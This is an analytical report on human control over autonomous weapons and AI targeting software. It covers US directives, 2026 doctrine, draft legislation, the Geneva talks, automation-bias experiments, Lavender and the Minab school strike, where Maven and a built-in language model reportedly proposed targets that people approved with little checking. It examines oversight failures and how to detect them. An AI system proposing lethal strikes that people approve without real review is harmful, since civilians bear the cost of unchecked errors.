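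The duty to call off an attack applies when it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, but a commander who has lost contact with the weapon would not find this out. On a narrow reading, she has done nothing wrong. On a broader reading, feasible precautions include keeping some way to notice the mistake and stop the weapon, so she should not have launched it without one.

States also disagree about how far the rule on doubt applies to forces under threat. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the rule applies only to substantial doubt and does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The captain of USS Vincennes, who faced an aircraft that his forces classed as "unidentified assumed hostile", could have made a similar argument.

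Governments also set rules of engagement, which can be stricter than the law, and some of these specify when an attack needs higher approval. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that, during that year's invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any air strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the revised directive, requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, though people sometimes say it does.

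In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said the right level of judgement could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. It also said that human judgement does not require manual control, and that a person can exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. By this standard, a commander who activates the anti-ship weapon in an empty sea may already have exercised enough judgement.

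The directive is more specific about design. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get an operator's input before continuing. Trained operators must be able to see the weapon's status and switch its functions on and off.

The directive does require senior officials to approve the weapon itself. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon starts, the Pentagon's under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before the weapon goes into service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment can require a new review.

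Four groups of weapons are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, provided they have no autonomous mode;
- autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against equipment in "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave little time or involve too many threats at once;
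- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

These weapons still need ordinary approval, testing and a design that allows human judgement.

A Phalanx gun that defends a crewed warship against missiles fits the exemption for time-critical attacks. An AMRAAM missile counts as semi-autonomous because the pilot selects the target. A drone that attacks alone after losing its radio link cannot use the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, even if a person normally approves its attacks, because it has a mode in which it selects targets itself. In the 2012 version, the Department of Defense required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft not select new targets by themselves when communications failed.

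Time pressure alone therefore does not exempt a weapon from the senior review. The weapon must also be supervised, defend something nearby, and target equipment. The directive does not forbid a gun that selects and shoots people by itself, but such a gun would need the review however little time its operators had. An aircraft is equipment even with a pilot inside, so on a plain reading the exemption could cover a weapon that fires at a crewed aircraft approaching a ship. A mistaken attack may kill more people in that case than in any other.

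The 2023 revision added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The original reason for acting without approval applies less strongly to an empty vehicle than to a crewed ship, because a delay would usually endanger property rather than sailors' lives.

The review may have had little effect. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, notes that senior officials can waive it for urgent military need. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had needed the review since the policy began. The policy may have discouraged developers from proposing weapons that would need it, or the exemptions may have covered everything they wanted to build.

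The directive does not cover cyber operations, mines, unarmed craft or systems that are not weapons. Maven seems to belong to the last group because it is a decision-support system. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argue that the Pentagon should extend its definition to the software that commands weapons. Such software may soon choose targets and assign drones to them without an operator, so a definition limited to the drones would leave out the software making those decisions. Their argument is convincing for that kind of software, but their proposed definition still covers only systems that can engage without further human intervention. If officers must approve Maven's proposals, it would stay outside the definition, even if they approved every one.

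### The targeting doctrine and the order to rewrite the directive

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, which covers how the US armed forces decide what to attack. It did not publish the text, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and described it in an article that NDTV republished. According to a new chapter on the future of targeting, humans currently initiate actions, and the armed forces will move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, that is a move from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

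Doctrine guides officers but does not authorise weapons, and this chapter describes a future, not a rule now in force. The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and leaves commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It also says that AI-assisted decisions need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. That omission matters because an AI-initiated attack goes ahead unless the person monitoring it intervenes.

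A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official did not say which decisions are critical. The Navy's Phalanx gun system has been able to select targets by itself since 1980, so the official's statement can be true only if it doesn't cover older automation of that kind.

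On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it annually after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a memorandum on AI in national security. By late November the Pentagon had apparently not published an update, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

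The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what an update would change. It directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI quickly, but also to make sure that AI systems are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition, and the memorandum does not require a person to approve attacks. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned the Pentagon in a letter against a revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement, according to his office.

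In a later memo, dated 28 September, defence secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also set a target of 10 days for legal reviews of such weapons. The memo covers the approvals troops need before they receive and operate a weapon, and does not change the rules on using it. Faster approvals could get better weapons to bases sooner, but would not give operators more time to decide whether to fire.

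### The Senate's draft for the 2027 defence bill

Congress may turn parts of the directive into law, which a defence secretary could not then rewrite alone. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual law that sets defence policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes what the draft requires. It repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and then says more about what a system needs:

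- Operators must be able to supervise it, intervene and end what it is doing.
- It must have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control.
- It must give its controllers enough data to monitor it.
- It must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

The draft would also write the senior review into law, set criteria for testing, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Records of near misses could be especially valuable, because nobody can estimate an error rate from disasters alone. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would have to check the systems, but the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

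None of these provisions would make a person approve each shot. The committee largely accepted lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to take full advantage of them. The draft would require that people be able to supervise and stop them, but it is unclear how this would apply to a drone whose link the enemy has jammed. The drone could continue on its own if its design only has to allow intervention while the link works, but not if it must allow intervention at all times. The draft is much stricter on nuclear weapons and would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate one.

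The bill's future was uncertain in late 2026. The House Armed Services Committee had approved its version on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026), and the two chambers have to agree on one text. That negotiation was still to come on 17 November (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026), and a dispute over military spending made it harder. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Senate committee, told reporters he expected the policy bill and the spending bill to "get resolved at the same time" (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). Government funding was due to run out on 11 December. If Congress does not pass the bill before the newly elected members take their seats in January 2027, the new Congress will have to start again.

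### MIL-STD-882 and the time to intervene

Engineers use MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, to decide how carefully to treat a dangerous function. Directive 3000.09 cites revision E, issued in 2012 and amended in 2023. Engineers list what could go wrong with a system and put each possible accident in one of four severity classes, based on harm to people, financial loss and environmental damage.

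| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury that costs no working days | Less than $100,000 |

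The worst result determines the class, so accidents that kill one person, kill 290 people, or destroy a $10 million radar are all catastrophic. The classes help decide which hazards engineers must examine most closely. They are much less useful to a commander who must choose between an airliner and a ship, because the loss of either is in the top class.

For hardware, engineers assess risk by combining the severity of an accident with its probability. They usually can't estimate the probability that software will fail, so under the standard they assess how much control the software has and whether a person or another system could intervene. The highest class, "autonomous", is for software that controls dangerous hardware with no possibility of detecting a fault and intervening in time. The next class, "semi-autonomous", includes software that leaves time for an independent safety mechanism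 to intervene. Lower classes cover software whose commands need something else to complete them, and software that only supplies information for a person's decision.

These classes determine how much work engineers must do before they can call the software safe. If a fault could kill, autonomous and semi-autonomous software both need the most thorough treatment, including code analysis as well as safety tests, even if an operator can veto the software's actions. The chance to intervene lowers the requirement only when the worst possible result is less than catastrophic.

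Software that only informs a person gets less scrutiny, even if a fault in it could contribute to a death. Less scrutiny is reasonable only if the person checks the information independently, so engineers should classify such software by how people actually use it.

MIL-STD-882 requires an official to accept any risk that the engineers have not eliminated, and a higher risk needs a more senior official. The standard does not require a person to approve a shot.

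### "Meaningful human control" and what states propose

Campaigners and many governments want a stronger standard than "appropriate" judgement. They usually call it "meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The idea is that a person must have enough information about the target and surroundings, enough time to think, and a real ability to prevent or stop the attack. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is technically in the loop but would not have meaningful control.

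"Meaningful human control" has two weaknesses as a legal standard. No weapons treaty contains the phrase, so governments that use it can mean different things. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that states have not even agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The phrase also doesn't specify how much time or information is enough. The US government further objects that a test based on control might favour manual operation where a machine would be more precise. However, the American alternative, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is at least as vague. A test based on particular facts, such as the review time and how often reviewers reject a proposal, would be easier to apply than either phrase.

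Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons would face limits on their targets, the length and area of their use, and the number of engagements. They could be used only where civilians are absent, and a person would have to be able to supervise and deactivate them. Under this proposal, the kind of target matters more than the time available. A Phalanx, a gun that defends ships, could still fire at missiles by itself, but an autonomous gun could not fire at soldiers, even if they were about to overrun a base. Commanders might object that more of their own troops would die, and the Red Cross would reply that a machine cannot reliably tell an attacker from someone surrendering.

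Britain wants people involved but does not require a person to approve each attack. In its 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the government opposed weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". It said this involvement could be real-time supervision or limits people set before activating the weapon. An anti-ship weapon in an empty sea and a supervised air-defence gun could both meet this standard.

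China has called for a ban on only a very narrow class of autonomous weapons. Its 2018 paper for the Geneva talks described weapons that are lethal, act without human intervention throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Almost any real weapon would fall outside that description, since an off switch would be enough to exclude it. In 2022 China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, with features of this kind, and "acceptable" ones that remain under human control. Its position would therefore allow a wide range of weapons that select their own targets.

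### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Its separate protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and its members could add a protocol on autonomous weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

In September 2026 the group of government experts that runs these talks agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be legally binding. Earlier drafts had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that combines American and campaigners' vocabulary. On 29 October, 163 states voted for a UN resolution that called for negotiations. A week earlier, the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer had circulated a plan for 15 days of negotiation in each of the next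 two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A group of seven countries had wanted to finish the negotiations in 2027.

The convention's review conference met from 16 to 20 November and ended early the next morning with a weaker mandate than most of those states had sought. The experts will have two years to produce an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reported. Most countries at the conference supported binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites Swiss radio and television. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead.

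Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both are right, but commanders will have no new rule to follow until 2028 at the earliest, and governments will keep buying weapons in the meantime. States that want stronger rules could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997. The countries with the most advanced weapons probably would not join, so the treaty would not bind them.

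### What triggers human approval

The rules differ in what they regulate and how binding they are. The table shows what makes a person's decision necessary under each one.

| Rule | Status | What triggers a human decision | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Binding | Any attack; the time available affects how much checking is feasible | Verify the target and weigh civilian harm, possibly in advance |
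| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy; the president has ordered an update | Kind of weapon; the exemptions depend on the target, what the weapon defends and supervision | Approve the weapon before development and before use |
| April 2026 doctrine | Pentagon guidance | No specific trigger in the reported text | Monitor actions that AI initiates, in future systems |
| Senate draft | Not yet law | Kind of weapon; nuclear launch | Supervise and be able to stop the weapon; make any nuclear launch decision |
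| MIL-STD-882E | Engineering standard | Severity of a possible accident and the software's degree of control | Accept the risk that remains |
| Red Cross proposal | Proposal | Type of target, predictability, place and duration | Set limits, supervise and be able to deactivate the weapon |
| British policy | National policy | Context | Supervise the weapon or set its limits in advance |
| Chinese position | Negotiating position | Whether people can control and stop the weapon | Keep it under human control |

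Apart from the nuclear ban, none of these rules requires a person to approve every engagement simply because it is lethal. The requirements are usually looser when time is short and stricter when the targets are people. This roughly follows the reasoning about error and delay, since shooting down a missile by mistake does less harm than killing a bystander.

The rules require testing, but they give no error rate below which a machine may fire without approval. Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon's research chief to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it contains no figures. Commanders and officials therefore have to decide how accurate a machine must be.

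### Why nuclear launch is different

A nuclear-armed missile can travel between continents in about half an hour, and one launched from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. After officers detect and assess the launch, a president may have only a few minutes to decide how to respond. The need to react quickly justifies letting a Phalanx fire without approval, and the same argument could be made for automatic nuclear retaliation.

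The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The main reason is that firing quickly achieves much less with nuclear weapons. A Phalanx destroys the missile that threatens the ship, whereas a nuclear counterattack does not stop the warheads already on their way. A country that waits could lose its land-based missiles, but its submarines at sea would probably survive and could retaliate hours later. Delay therefore adds little to the harm from a real attack, while a mistaken launch could start a nuclear war and kill millions of people.

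No country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, so every warning of such an attack has been false. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. A machine that retaliated after every confident warning would have launched a nuclear strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches.

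The argument for automating nuclear retaliation is that an enemy may be more tempted to launch a surprise attack if it believes the attack could kill a country's leaders before they give an order. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible even if that happened, though it reportedly left the final launch to officers in a bunker. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear strategy, argued that shrinking warning times might require the United States to build an automated system. Such a system would strengthen deterrence only if it never treated a false alarm as an attack, and nobody could test it under the conditions of a real nuclear war. Submarines that are hard to find and clear rules on who takes command if the president dies also reduce the temptation to attack, without that risk.

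The Senate's ban would cover only the decision to launch or detonate. AI could still help detect missiles and select nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the Arms Control Association says the committee left that ban out of its draft. A president could therefore keep the sole right to decide but have only a few minutes to question a warning produced by software.

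## Checking targets that an AI proposes

When decision-support software proposes targets for planned attacks, the main danger is that an officer with the sole right to approve a strike will approve it without checking anything. Officers usually have time to check these targets, but they lose it if they try to keep up with software that proposes targets faster than people can review them.

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes between inherent and induced shortages of time. An inherent shortage comes from the threat, such as a nuclear missile that will arrive in under half an hour. Commanders create an induced shortage when they press people to decide at the software's pace, and they can end it by approving fewer targets or assigning more reviewers.

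### What a reviewer has to do

Suppose software proposes a strike on a warehouse that it has labelled a missile store. The reviewer needs to see the evidence behind the label, including the images, the reports and their dates. If she is in a hurry, she may read only the label and the software's confidence score. Amoroso and colleagues explain this by citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that people build the best story they can from the information they have and neglect what is missing. If nobody has photographed the warehouse for five years, she may see nothing on her screen that prompts her to ask what has changed.

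The reviewer then has to compare the evidence with an independent source. Two reports that repeat the same old database entry count as one source, even if they come from different offices. A new satellite image would be independent, but getting one may take hours. The quickest check is to search the database that the software used, but this will usually confirm the software's answer even when that answer is wrong.

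An analyst can also check a target independently by looking at the image before seeing the software's label. According to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. The software may have improved since, but analysts who accept its labels without checking lose any accuracy advantage they still have.

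Even if a proposed target, such as a warehouse, does hold missiles, the reviewer must look for civilians inside and nearby. One image cannot show how people use a place throughout the day, and a street empty at dawn may be full of children at eight. A hurried reviewer may treat a record that mentions no civilians as evidence that there are none, even though nobody may have looked for them.

The reviewer must also be free to refuse. Amoroso and colleagues point out that the incentives favour approval. An officer who wrongly overrides the software takes the blame personally, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software. Refusing also takes longer than approving if the reviewer must justify a refusal in writing but can approve with one click. A commander could correct this imbalance by asking for written reasons in both cases. Reviewers could also have a third option, "not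 enough evidence", which sends the target back for more work without counting against anyone.

### Experiments on automation bias

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) measured how a timer changes the way people use an AI's advice. In the main experiment, 316 adults recruited online played doctors prescribing medicines to sick aliens. Each case was a logic puzzle, and the screen showed everything needed to solve it, so participants could always check the AI's advice. The researchers set the AI to recommend the best medicine in 60% of cases, a second-best one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%.

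Some participants had a 60-second timer for each case, which they could overrun without penalty, and others had no timer. Some saw the advice with the question, while others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the advice. Participants scored one point for the best medicine and half a point for the second-best.

| Arrangement | Followed flawed advice | Time per case | Average score |
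|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with the question, no timer | 41% | 76 s | 77% |
| Advice with the question, timer | 59% | 41 s | 74% |
| Advice after a first answer, no timer | 36% | 79 s | 79% |
| Advice after a first answer, timer | 44% | 55 s | 76% |
| No advice, no timer | – | 86 s | 66% |
| No advice, timer | – | 44 s | 51% |

When the AI's advice came with the question, the timer made people much more likely to follow flawed advice. Their average score hardly fell, because the AI was right more than half the time. An army that measured only average accuracy could therefore fail to notice that its reviewers were catching fewer errors.

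When people under the timer had to answer before seeing the advice, they took 14 seconds longer and followed flawed advice in 44% of cases instead of 59%. An officer planning a strike days ahead can spare 14 seconds. People under the timer scored far worse without any advice, so the experiment does not support removing it.

An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, gave less clear results. Each participant worked four five-minute shifts, two with the timer on and two with it off. The timer did not significantly increase how often people followed flawed advice, but people who had worked under it kept up much the same pace after it was gone. If officers behave the same way, those who learn to review targets during an intense first week of war may go on reviewing them too quickly in a quiet month.

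Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who followed a lot of flawed advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half. The half of the participants who followed it least scored better than both the AI alone and people without advice. Under the timer, the other half did no better than the AI alone. An army could use a similar test to choose its reviewers.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Colin Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments on simulated decisions to kill. More than 500 people in total briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, identified one of them from memory, and decided whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people usually reversed their decision. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, but their final answers were right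 only about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of the image to rely on, so they reasonably gave weight to a second opinion. A reviewer who can reopen the image should do better, so the result is most relevant to reviewers who see a target for a few seconds and cannot look again.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested a much larger sample in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This pattern is a reason to test officers after a short course on AI, but it doesn't prove that the course would make them too trusting, because the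 researchers did not assign people to levels of knowledge.

All three teams tested civilians, and nobody's life depended on the answers. Military officers may be more careful because of their training, or less careful after approving hundreds of sound proposals. Armed forces could test this cheaply by repeating the experiments with serving analysts and old imagery.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

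In April 2024 the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported on Lavender, software that the Israeli army had allegedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. Their sources were anonymous intelligence officers. One of them, whom Amoroso and colleagues quote, said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. Some of the people it marked by mistake had only a loose connection to a militant group, or none.

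If this account is accurate, the review could catch very few of Lavender's errors. Checking that a target is male catches the error when the software has marked a woman, but not when it has marked a male civilian. For example, a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target can check 180 in an hour. At an error rate of 10%, 18 of those would be wrongly marked, and he would approve every man among them.

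The two outlets had reported similar pressure in 2023 around another Israeli system, the Gospel. Their sources said that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that reviewers felt their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced. If so, the pressure to produce targets created the shortage of time to check them.

The Israeli army denied the central claim. In a statement to the *Guardian* in April 2024, it said it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The army's and the officers' accounts could both be partly true, since analysts may not always have followed those rules. Records of how long each approval took and how many proposals reviewers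 refused could settle much of the dispute.

Amoroso and colleagues treat the 10% figure as established and conclude that Israel accepted a virtual certainty of attacking people it had no right to attack, in breach of the rules on distinction and proportionality. Anonymous testimony can't support a conclusion that strong. The same reasoning would also apply to any army that makes thousands of strikes, because even with excellent checks it is virtually certain to hit some wrong targets. Their argument about precautions is stronger. If officers could have taken ten minutes to check a target but took 20 seconds, they did not do everything feasible to verify it.

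### The Iran war and the school in Minab

The Pentagon's chief AI officer told a conference in March that in the 2026 war with Iran, Maven identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed a method of attack and munitions (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Claude, a language model built into Maven, reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the war as the first in which American forces used AI for target selection at scale.

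On that day, 28 February, two American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the missiles struck at about 10.45 am.

The Pentagon had not published its investigation by mid-October. Most of the public account comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, so the many articles that repeat it amount to one source. According to the summary in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, the school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground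 markings. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

NDTV also cites a *New York Times* report that targeting officials used a seven-year-old image that did not show the school. That account is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, and the full investigation may explain the discrepancy. On either account, a careful look at a recent image would probably have stopped the strike.

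Sources told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that senior officers bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the officers did this for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, the Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess the risk to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the school in Minab before the attack.

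The Pentagon's investigators reportedly concluded that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with faulty intelligence and old images. In earlier wars, staff spent hours preparing a list of targets, and Maven helped cut much of that work to minutes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

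The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that these findings do not show that an AI chose the school by itself. The wrong classification was years old. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said people were at fault. The two accounts conflict less than that headline suggests, because staff who wrongly trust software to catch old data are making a human error of the kind that automation bias produces.

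An essay in Lawfare argues that the real problem was a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it. The outdated record could have put the school on a list that people compiled by hand. However, staff who spent hours on the list would have had more chances to notice a playground, though we can't know whether they would have noticed it.

These reports are consistent with Admiral Cooper's assurance that people always make the final decision to shoot, but human approval of the strike on the school did not protect the children inside.

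Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN-backed fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission's report went to the UN Human Rights Council, which the White House dismissed as having achieved nothing for human rights.

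Officials planned to hold back the Pentagon's report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' sources, although it had been nearly complete for months. The House version of the defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. Those 30 days would not start until the report is complete, and the Pentagon still describes the investigation as ongoing.

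Since the Minab strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. The functions have found some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the matter. They could catch a similar error if Maven has access to the system where an analyst left a warning, but they could also encourage staff to rely on the software even more.

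### Telling whether review works

A high approval rate is a poor measure of how well a reviewer catches errors. Suppose, for illustration, that software proposes 1,000 targets, 10 of them wrong, and two reviewers each approve 990 (99%). One may have rejected all 10 wrong targets, while the other rejected 10 correct ones.

| | Excellent reviewer | Useless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals refused | 10 | 10 |
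| Wrong targets refused | 9 | 0 |
| Sound targets refused | 1 | 10 |
| Wrong targets approved | 1 | 10 |

The two reviewers differ in their catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer refuses. The excellent reviewer catches 90%, which cuts the rate of wrong engagements from 1% to about 0.1%. The useless reviewer catches none, so the rate stays at about 1%. He also refuses ten real targets, so the army would do better without him.

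Knowing the software's error rate can show that a reviewer is missing errors, but it can't prove that he is catching them. If 100 of the 1,000 proposals were wrong, a reviewer who refused only 10 would have let at least 90 wrong targets through, even if all 10 refusals were correct. If 10 were wrong, the same refusal rate would fit either column of the table. A change in the refusal rate is a more useful warning sign. If a team refuses 8% of proposals in a calm week and 1% when the number of proposals triples, it has probably lowered its standards, unless the software has suddenly improved.

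The time an officer spends reviewing each proposed target is more useful for detecting poor reviews than for confirming good ones. If a trained analyst needs at least 90 seconds to open the images, check their dates and look for civilians, an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds has not done a full check. But an officer who takes five minutes may have spent most of that time on something else. A log of which images and reports the officer opened would be more informative.

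Examiners can measure the catch rate directly by inserting proposals they know to be wrong, such as a clinic labelled as a barracks, and counting how many the reviewer refuses. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Reviewers should know that some proposals are planted, but not which ones. Examiners also need a reliable way to remove every planted proposal before it reaches a unit that could fire, because otherwise the test could lead to a real attack that kills the people in the clinic.

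Examiners need many plants, because a reviewer who catches only 86% of them on average would still catch all 20 in a test about one time in twenty. Examiners should also keep plants rare, because people look harder when they expect to find something. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers missed 7% of target objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who faces a plant in every second proposal may therefore seem far more alert than he is on an ordinary day. Testing over months gives examiners enough cases without making plants common.

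The planted errors must also resemble the mistakes that matter. An attentive reviewer who saw only the targeting database and an old image might have approved the strike in Minab. Examiners can test for that failure by planting an outdated record in a copy of the database and leaving the correction where an analyst would have filed it. If no reviewer rejects the target, the problem may be the data they were given.

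Swaroop and colleagues' experiment shows how to compare error with and without a reviewer. People working alone under a timer scored 51%, and the AI alone would have scored 70%. People who saw the AI's advice with the question scored 74%, about four points more than the AI alone. An army can make the same comparison using past cases whose correct answers it knows.

The comparison is harder with real strikes. Armed forces may never learn who was in a building they destroyed, and they rarely find out whether a target they refused was genuine. A second team could take more time to re-examine a random sample of approved and refused proposals, ideally before the strikes. But if 1% of approvals are wrong, a sample of 100 approvals will contain one error on average, too few to judge a reviewer. Such audits are better at revealing kinds of error nobody thought to plant.

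### Extending human control to decision support

Amoroso and colleagues want to extend "meaningful human control", which campaigners usually demand for autonomous weapons, to decision-support systems. They adapt the Red Cross's position on autonomous weapons to require that people be able to judge whether the software's inferences are true, form a considered view of its recommendations, estimate the real effects of acting on them, and filter its advice. Someone who has the authority to refuse but cannot do these things would not count as being in control.

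They propose three measures to make this possible. Designers should build systems around the limits of human attention, for example by slowing the process at high-stakes decisions and warning users who may be relying too much on the software. Armed forces should define who is responsible for what, from design to use. Besides the procedure, training should teach officers where AI tends to fail and make them sceptical of its advice.

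In a system like Maven, the design measure could stop an officer from approving a target until she has recorded her own judgement and opened a recent image. The answer-first results from Swaroop and colleagues' experiment give this some support. Clear responsibilities would address a gap that Minab exposed. Some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence, while its maker said that this was not its job. A commander following the proposal would name who must confirm the age of the evidence and who must look for civilians, and would not let the strike proceed until both checks were done.

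The proposal would also cover software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. The scholars would prefer a binding treaty but recognise that relations between the major powers make one unlikely. Their second choice is to put the requirements into national doctrine and military manuals, which a defence ministry could do on its own.

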